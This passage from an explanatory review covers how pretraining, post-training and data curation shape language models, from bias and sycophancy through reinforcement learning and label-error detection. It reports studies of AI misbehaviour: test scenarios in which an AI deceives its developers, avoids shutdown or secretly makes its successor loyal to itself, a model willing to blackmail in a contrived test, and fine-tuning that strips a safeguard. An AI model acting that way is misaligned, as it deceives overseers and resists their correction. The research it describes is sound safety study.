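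Training a model on balanced task data may not overwrite what it picked up in pretraining. Steed and colleagues gave RoBERTa equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation, but the model's gender differences barely changed. Changes of this kind sometimes helped, but only in models without pretraining. The researchers suggest that counting pronouns is a crude way to measure bias, because the wording of the biographies still differs between women and men. The pretrained model's own associations may also have replaced the associations that balancing removed from the data.

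The experiments therefore show that task data alone can produce a bias, but not that task training erases a pretrained one. The web pages used in pretraining and the biographies used for the task contain many of the same associations, so either source might be enough to produce the same bias. If so, removing the bias requires dealing with both.

Post-training can also create biases that the base model barely shows. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a remark by the user that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or a false record of the model having already chosen an answer. They counted a "flip" whenever a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the answer the cue suggested.

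| Model family | Flips by the base model | Flips after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

The counts overstate the contrast somewhat, because an answer counts as a flip only if the model answered the plain question correctly, and OLMo 2's base model did so less often than the post-trained version. But among the plain questions it answered correctly, OLMo 2 still flipped on only 5.3 percent before post-training, compared with 57.7 percent after the first step, training on example conversations.

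The researchers also checked whether the base models had the tendency internally without acting on it, by searching their internal signals for anything that predicted where the post-trained version would change its answer. For most cues, they found little beyond a sign of how hard the question was. The exception was an open suggestion by the user, which left a clear trace in the base models. Post-training seems to have made the models change their answers in response to a suggestion that the base models already registered internally.

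Qwen 2.5 is the only family that does not fit the pattern. Its developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the base model may have picked up the habit from that data, but they did not test this. If they are right, post-training one model can bias the pretraining data of the next.

These findings concern deference to cues, so they don't contradict the evidence that stereotypes come from pretraining. Ordinary text contains many stereotypes, but probably far fewer exchanges in which an assistant has to decide how much weight to give a user's opinion. Post-training supplies many of those exchanges.

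### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

The most direct way to find out how much of pretraining survives is to vary the pretraining data and then give every model the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. Novels, news and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A language model that learns to predict such text might behave like the AIs it describes when it later has to act as an AI assistant.

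The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web data. For another, they removed documents about AI, which were about 9 percent of the total. For the other two, they kept the ordinary data and added artificial documents, equal to about 1 percent of it, in which AI systems face a difficult choice. The AI systems behave badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

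They tested the models on scenarios with two options. In the misaligned option, the AI would deceive its developers, avoid being shut down, or otherwise pursue its own ends. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before and after post-training, which was the same for every model and used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

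| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Documents about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

In the base models, documents about well-behaved AI lowered the share of misaligned answers by 35.5 percentage points compared with ordinary data. After post-training, the difference was 21.7 points, or 24.2 points with the added instruction, so 60 to 70 percent of the effect remained. The documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, which could have made the test too easy. But on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the difference shrank by a similar proportion, from 33.7 to 19.6 points without the added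 instruction.

The effects of the other two changes did not last as well. Removing documents about AI made a difference of 13.8 points in the base model, but only 4.1 points after post-training. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer internal picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour. This can't fully explain the result, because when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the model was still more misaligned than the ordinary one after post-training, at about 45 percent.

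The surviving effect may be smaller in models with more thorough post-training. The safety examples in this experiment dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking, so they were unlikely to shift the model's answers to these questions in either direction. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, two open models of similar size that did not use the method, chose the misaligned option only 17.3 and 15.2 percent of the time. The researchers ran each version of the training only once and did not try reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Choosing between two written options is also very different from having the chance to deceive someone. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

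The content of the added documents mattered a lot. In a separate comparison, stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about the kinds of choice in the test.

The timing made less difference. In another version of the experiment, the researchers took the finished base model trained on ordinary data and trained it on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. Its misaligned share fell from 44.7 to 0.9 percent. After post-training it was 15.2 percent, close to the 13.2 percent of the model that had seen eleven times as many of these documents from the start. As far as this test could measure, a short round of further training changed most of what the model had picked up about AI from half a trillion tokens of text.

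## Can later training supply skills and facts that pretraining lacked?

Adding new material after pretraining often works. The few hundred new photographs that improved the skin-cancer programs described earlier are one example.

Much of the post-training of current language models trains them on problems whose answers a program can check, without showing them any solutions. The checker provides external information, but each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. Researchers disagree about whether this training can give a model skills it lacked.

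### Learning from checked attempts

This kind of practice is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the studies below use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training procedure then gives each answer an "advantage":

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

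Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on a large open model, describes training with 16 attempts per problem. If one attempt is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from the rewards for such a problem, so it learns least from the hardest problems.

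If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model writes a particular solution once in a million attempts on average, the chance that it appears in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.999999^128, or about 1 in 7,800.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 128 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
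|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | over 99.99% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 72% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 12% | 693 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.013% | about 693,000 |

A model that gets better at easy problems during training may become more likely to solve hard ones, so a solution that is out of reach at the start may become reachable later. Much of the disagreement is about how often this happens.

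To study whether later training adds new skills, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems. Pass@k for a large k, such as 128 or 256, estimates how many it can solve at all. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve, which researchers call sharpening. If pass@256 rises too, the model can now solve problems it couldn't before.

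### An experiment with known pretraining data

Outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial model's pretraining data, so it is hard for them to tell whether a skill is new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems, such as working out how many animals live in a group of zoos. Difficulty depended on the number of arithmetic operations, and the same calculation could appear as a story about schools or a film festival. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

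In the first experiment, the researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

For problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems beyond the pretraining range, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any in either stage of training. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little because the model almost never earned a reward.

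The second experiment tested transfer to a new setting. The pretraining data contained zoo problems of every difficulty from 2 to 20 operations, but only the simplest school problems, with two operations. School problems made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of the data. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning, split evenly between zoo and school problems, at all difficulties.

With 0 or 0.1 percent exposure to very easy school problems in pretraining, the models did not learn to solve harder ones, even after a large amount of later practice on them, though they could already do the same arithmetic in problems about zoos. With 1 percent exposure, they learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

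The 1 percent threshold does not hold in every case. In another of the researchers' experiments, school problems again made up only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, but they covered the full range of difficulty. This was enough for substantial transfer, even when the reinforcement learning included no school problems. Transfer therefore depends on what the examples cover as well as how many there are.

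The experiments also don't separate the share of the data from the amount. Here 1 percent was about 100 million tokens, while even 0.1 percent of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the K2-Horizon model described earlier would be about 15 billion. The web text used to train a large model also mentions schools in many other contexts, whereas the training data for the 0 percent group never mentioned them.

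Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed amount of computing power. One approach divided it between ordinary training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, with worked solutions, and reinforcement learning on problems in the same range. This approach scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. The worked solutions were new data, and they gave the model more successes to build on.

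### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and image interpretation problems, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did.

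A simplified example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 56% |

The model is four times as reliable on average, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

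The base models might have been guessing, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning if it has enough attempts. To check, the researchers read the answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics, the base model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. The coding results followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests for code.

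The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, leaves a model's reasoning bounded by its base model. They contrasted this with distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given. This fits the distinction at the start of this section, since the stronger model's solutions are new data.

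Other studies have found that reinforcement learning does enable models to solve new problems. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to snapshots saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2 percent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt (pass@1). Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 percent, and also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). When the researchers trained the model on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

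They infer that sharpening comes from the worked solutions that usually precede reinforcement learning, not from reinforcement learning itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also found sharpening when they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to show a base model overtaking its trained version. The headline results also exclude the runs on very early snapshots that failed to improve.

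The starting model seems to make a large difference. Cai and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. Pass@256 rose by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by about 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. On average, it fell by 0.5 points, which by itself would look like sharpening.

The clearest case of a new skill comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on a puzzle in which fixed rules replace groups of letters with single letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". During reinforcement learning, the model then had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward only for a correctly formatted answer that ended in the right letter.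 On the harder puzzles, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the token limit.

The base model solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step and see how the model solved these puzzles. Pretraining had only shown it rules applied one at a time, but it had begun to combine them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a".

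The experiment also shows why failed attempts are useful for training. Some successful answers contained invalid shortcuts that happened not to make the answer wrong. A simpler method, which trains the model only on its own successful answers, reinforced those shortcuts along with the valid ones. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it made the model less likely to use shortcuts that were common in the failures.

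Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They tested 40 circuits at each of the four levels where the step-by-step route was too long. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Before, it had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. It also used a shortcut that no demonstration had shown and no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

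The shortcuts follow from the rules, as good chess moves do, so the model needed no new facts to find them. Even before reinforcement learning, it solved half of the easiest test puzzles within 64 attempts, so it could earn rewards and learn from them.

### Whole solutions and their ingredients

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new skills has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. Two measurements matter. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution. The other is how well it performs each step of the solution when someone sets the step as a separate task. Together they give three situations:

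- *Amplification.* The model can do every step and sometimes produces a full solution. Reinforcement learning makes these successes more frequent.
- *Composition-limited.* The model can do every step but almost never puts them together. Reinforcement learning works only if the model occasionally succeeds by chance.
- *Acquisition-limited.* The model can't do some of the steps. It probably needs new training data first.

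Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 58214 gives 82145 and then 12145. The test problems required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu gave copies of three small language models different amounts of training on worked examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 150 new problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

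| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 100 mixed problems | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 mixed problems | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed problems | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed problems | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

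The models trained on F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but two of the three gained nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A hundred mixed examples were enough for reinforcement learning to improve them.

Gemma seems to be an exception because it started at zero and reached 50 percent, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 problems used for reinforcement learning at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. A skill can therefore be too rare to appear in a test with 64 attempts but still common enough for reinforcement learning to find.

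This account explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and coding problems, which base models can often solve with enough attempts, so they mostly observed amplification. The letter puzzles and the arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 operations required new combinations of familiar steps, and the models could build on their success with easier problems. The models that had never seen a school problem lacked some of the component skills. Bansal and colleagues found something similar on competition mathematics, where reinforcement learning worked less well. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-rich material to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

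The evidence is stronger for the first measurement than for the second. In Qu's experiment, nearly all the models that sometimes produced a full solution improved, and nearly all the others stayed at zero. But the models trained on F and 300 mixed problems improved a lot while still failing almost every separate test of G. They could apparently use G within a longer solution but not when asked for it alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish whether testing the steps improves a forecast based on full solutions. The models had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the task was artificial, and the explanation of earlier disputes came after their results were known.

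None of these studies directly measures what happens in the largest models, which have far more varied pretraining data and much longer reinforcement learning. The proof about invariant subspaces described earlier shows that such models can find solutions nobody had written down, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because we can't tell from the proof alone which stage of training made it possible.

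If a model never succeeds, a few worked solutions may be enough to get it started. Cai and colleagues first gave each model up to 256 attempts at every training problem. They then picked 10 problems it rarely solved and 10 that were slightly too hard for it, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those 20 before applying reinforcement learning. They did this three times, and average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models.

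Across the five models, 538 test problems were unsolved at the start, and the models solved 226 of them after the new training. At the end, 350 problems were unsolved, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others. Ordinary reinforcement learning did better than this method on some tests of Qwen3-8B, so the extra solutions help most where a model would otherwise earn few rewards.

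### Facts that a model has memorised but cannot use

Practice is much less useful for facts. Suppose a person's date of birth never appeared in a model's training data. If the year could be any of 200 and every month has 28 days, there are 67,200 possible dates. The model could guess until a checker accepted one, but the checker would already need to contain the date. Adding the date to the training data would be far easier.

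Even that may not be enough for the model to answer questions about it, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, discovered. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a date of birth, a home town, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on a six-sentence biography of each person. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", and tested it on the other half. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples.)

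The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to any fact, it predicted the first token of that fact more than 99 percent of the time. Yet it correctly answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, nor did showing the model each biography more than a thousand times.

The cause was the way the model had stored the facts. Every biography gave the same kinds of facts in the same order, so the model could learn to predict the employer from all the preceding details (the name, date of birth, town, university and subject), but a question contains only the name. The researchers confirmed this by training a simple classifier to read the employer from the model's internal signals. The classifier was right about 2 percent of the time at earlier points in the biography, and 99.5 percent of the time just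 before the employer's name. Dates of birth came straight after the name in every biography, and the model answered 33 percent of questions about them correctly.

Varied wording made the facts usable. When the researchers pretrained a new model on five biographies of each person, each with different phrasing and sentence order, accuracy rose from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. The additional biographies contained no new facts, but they forced the model to connect each fact directly with the person's name.

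The benefit extended to people with only one biography. The researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and used only these added people in the fine-tuning questions. Accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the text about them had not changed. Adding a different kind of text, from encyclopaedia articles and books, did not have this effect.

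A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model's training data lacked the fact. In the experiment with single biographies, the fact was in both the data and the weights, but the model could produce it only after the right preceding text. The remedy is to rewrite the documents in several ways and train on them again, which requires the original text but no new research. The experiments used small models and invented biographies. Web text already describes well-known people in many different ways, so the problem is probably most serious for people and subjects that appear in only a few documents.

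Developers can fine-tune a model on facts it lacks, but this can have side effects. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than examples that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to questions about other facts. This may be because training a model to state things it has no basis for encourages it to do the same elsewhere.

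In more recent work, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their models on worked mathematics solutions, and average scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics fell by 4 to 8 points. Reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged. The solutions taught a skill rather than facts, so this result doesn't confirm the finding about false answers, but it does suggest that training on supplied text can disturb a model's existing knowledge more than reinforcement learning does.

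### A deliberate gap

Developers sometimes want a model to lack certain knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed documents about a hazardous subject from a pretraining dataset and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. These models had much less knowledge of the subject than a model trained on all the data, with no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities.

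The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models substantially resisted this training throughout. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of it as safeguards added after pretraining usually do.

Further training on unrelated text quickly weakened a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal signals whenever the hazardous subject comes up, but did not restore any knowledge to the filtered models. The safeguard had been masking knowledge that was still in the weights, and the filtered models had little of that knowledge to uncover.

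This result is compatible with the last section's, where training on 1 billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI, changed most of a model's answers about how an AI should act. A fairly small number of examples can shift a tendency, such as which of two described actions a model chooses. Technical knowledge consists of many separate facts, and a model may need to see each one several times in different forms. The study shows only that 300 million tokens were too few, and that is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the 550 billion used to train the models. A much larger collection might well have filled the gap.

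The filtered models could still use the hazardous material when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to read a text and use its contents. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, especially for models that can search for information.

### Retrieval as a repair

A system can fill gaps in a model's knowledge through retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that even a model trained to reason at length "can still answer only from what its weights encode", and examines whether reinforcement learning can teach a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters to use a search tool. Such training teaches the model to search and leaves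 the facts in the documents, where people can correct them without retraining the model.

Retrieval avoids the two problems with teaching facts through fine-tuning. The model doesn't have to connect a fact with a name in its weights, because the retrieved passage connects them, and its other knowledge is not disturbed, because the weights don't change. However, the correction lasts only while the passage is in the prompt. Because the model doesn't retain the fact, removing a document from the collection works much better than trying to remove a fact from a model.

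Retrieval can give a model information that its training data lacked, but only if somebody has written that information down. No document records whether the 400 applicants rejected by the lender in the earlier example would have repaid. If the retrieved documents contain errors, the model will tend to repeat them, as it would with errors in its training data.

Retrieval also depends on skills the model already has. A model that can't do the arithmetic in a problem may still fail with a textbook page in the prompt. And retrieved facts do not remove associations the model learned in pretraining, such as the covert stereotypes about dialect described earlier.

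## Can a model find and repair the faults in its own training set?

A training set can hold millions of examples, far more than people can check by hand. A model trained on those examples can help find the wrong ones, because an isolated error usually conflicts with the many correct examples that resemble it. Repairing the faults is harder, and some faults can't be found this way because they don't conflict with the other examples.

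### Finding wrong labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method for finding recorded errors. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photos, 600 labelled "dog" and 400 labelled "fox", and some of the labels are wrong. The method has five steps:

1. *Predict each label without having seen it.* Split the photos into four parts, train a model on three of them, and use it to estimate the probability of each label for the photos in the fourth. Repeat this until every photo has a prediction. A model that had trained on a photo might have memorised its wrong label.
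2. *Set a threshold for each label.* Average the predicted probability of "dog" over all photos labelled "dog", and do the same for "fox". Suppose the averages are 0.8 and 0.6. Using separate thresholds allows for a model that is generally more confident about dogs.
3. *Count the confident predictions.* A photo is probably a dog if its probability of "dog" is at least 0.8, and probably a fox if its probability of "fox" is at least 0.6. Leave out photos that reach neither threshold.
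4. *Scale up the counts* so that each row adds up to the number of photos with that label.
5. *Remove the mismatches* and train a new model on the rest.

| Given label | Probably dog | Probably fox | Left out | Estimated errors after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (600 photos) | 475 | 25 | 100 | 30 |
| Fox (400 photos) | 40 | 280 | 80 | 50 |

The estimate is therefore about 80 wrong labels, and the table identifies 65 photos to check. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error even when the predicted probabilities are somewhat off, as long as they fall on the right side of the thresholds. The proof assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category, so every fox photo is equally likely to be labeled "dog".

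In a later study, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten datasets that researchers use to test models. Five crowd workers looked at each suspicious example, and the researchers counted the label as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked a random sample. These are six of the ten:

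| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | about 390,000 | 3.9% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | about 5.1 million | 10.1% |

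On average across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed only about half of the flagged errors, so the method is better for choosing which labels people should check than for correcting them automatically. In ImageNet, the workers preferred the model's suggested label for 1,428 of the 5,440 flagged photos and kept the original label for 2,524. Accepting every suggestion would have spoiled more labels than it fixed. Removing the flagged examples is safer because it adds no new errors, although it discards some good data. In the 2019 study, removal made models trained on ImageNet moderately more accurate.

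The method also misses many errors. Experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet photos that it had not flagged, spending about 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 seconds for crowd workers. They found fault with 16 percent of the labels, which implies that ImageNet's true error rate is closer to 20 percent than to 6 percent. In most of these cases, the photo fit two labels equally well. Another 3.2 percent of the unflagged photos had a clearly wrong label, and the experts preferred the model's alternative. Across the whole dataset, that rate would produce roughly as many clear errors as the method had caught.

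### Errors that agree with each other

Confident learning looks for labels that disagree with a model's predictions, so it fails when the errors are consistent. Suppose 100 of the photos show arctic foxes in their white winter coats. If labellers called five of these "dog", a model trained on the others will usually predict "fox" for those five, and the method will flag them. If they called 95 of them "dog", the model will learn that white foxes are dogs. Its predictions will then match the 95 wrong labels, and the method may flag the five correct ones.

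This violates the proof's assumption, because white foxes are much more likely than red ones to get the wrong label. The method fails on shared errors, as averaging does.

A more capable model may reproduce consistent errors more closely. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet photos whose labels human workers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first at predicting the original, wrong labels and 29th at predicting the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from how the researchers chose the photos, since a model closely related to ResNet-18 had suggested the corrections. But NASNet had never trained on these photos, so it could match so many of the wrong labels only if the mistakes followed a pattern.

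The method does not help with gaps, because it can only check examples that are in the dataset. In the lender's files, it might flag a repaid loan that someone had entered as a default, but it could not check the 400 rejected applicants, who have no repayment label. Someone who knows the subject, or a language model that has learned about it from other text, can identify gaps, such as too few patients with dark skin in a collection of skin photographs, but somebody would still have to take the missing photographs.

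### Tracing behaviour to groups of examples

Most text used to train language models has no labels to check, so developers look for the examples that cause an unwanted behaviour instead. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes one method, which compares how different examples would change a model's internal signals. Developers hope to remove the behaviour by deleting the examples that cause it.

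Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to identify the examples before training starts. They work for Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the insides of models. They studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Developers use such pairs in post-training to make a model more likely to write answers like the better ones. The method has four steps:

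1. Run both answers in each pair through a model and break its internal signals into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as refusal or bold text.
2. Group the features that tend to occur together.
3. Sort the pairs into clusters on similar topics, and measure in each cluster whether a group of features appears more in the better answers or the worse ones.
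4. Compare the result with the rest of the dataset. A large difference is a prediction that training will strengthen or weaken that concept, and the cluster contains the examples responsible.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the actual changes for broad features of the answers, and 58 percent for behaviours that appear only with a particular kind of prompt. Goodfire, which sells the tool, gives only the higher figure in *Predictive Data Debugging*, its account of the research.

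The method did find things that nobody would have thought to test for, such as a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Some pairs reward answers to dangerous requests presented as fiction, and training on the dataset made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Others reward invented web links on sensitive subjects or praise for nonsensical theories of physics.

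Repairing these problems was harder than finding them. For the broad loss of safeguards, the most reliable remedy was to change the reward that guides training:

new reward = original reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted concept in the answer)

A larger λ penalises the concept more heavily. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse more harmless ones. The best remedy also made four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including the invented links and the flattery about physics, less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

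Deleting examples may not be enough. Bhalla and colleagues removed the pairs that matched the fan fiction, but training still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the example conversations from an earlier stage of training. The model had probably learned the behaviour there, and other pairs that reward fan fiction in general may have strengthened it.

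### Removing examples and replacing them

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published informal experiments that distinguish between two remedies, deleting the suspicious examples and replacing the answers in them. They studied habits of the company's Gemini 3 Flash model, including a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test.

The researchers trained the base model on 10,000 prompts from the dataset behind OLMo 3, an open model without these habits. Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, had written the answers. The habits largely disappeared when the researchers used the dataset's original answers, which two other models had written. The base model and the prompts were the same in both cases, so the answers were the main cause of the habits.

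In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. The researchers varied what happened to these cases:

| The 734 cases that mention a date | The other cases | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Yes |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as much as before |

Changing the answers in these examples was enough to create or remove the habit, so the researchers had found the right ones. But deleting the examples had almost no effect. Deleting 540 examples in which an answer involved role-play also had almost no effect on blackmail.

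One explanation is that the remaining answers contain milder versions of the habit that no filter catches. Another is that they all suggest the same kind of assistant, and the model infers how that assistant would behave. Google DeepMind's researchers could not tell which is right. In either case, deleting an example leaves the model to generalise from the rest, while replacing it gives the model evidence of what to do instead.

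Deletion worked much better in the experiment described earlier that filtered a hazardous subject out of the pretraining data. Facts are harder than habits to infer from other examples, and the remaining documents contained few of the technical facts, so the model had little to reconstruct them from.

### What rewriting text can add

Developers can also have a model rewrite the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's work with invented biographies showed that varied wording can make memorised facts usable without adding new ones.

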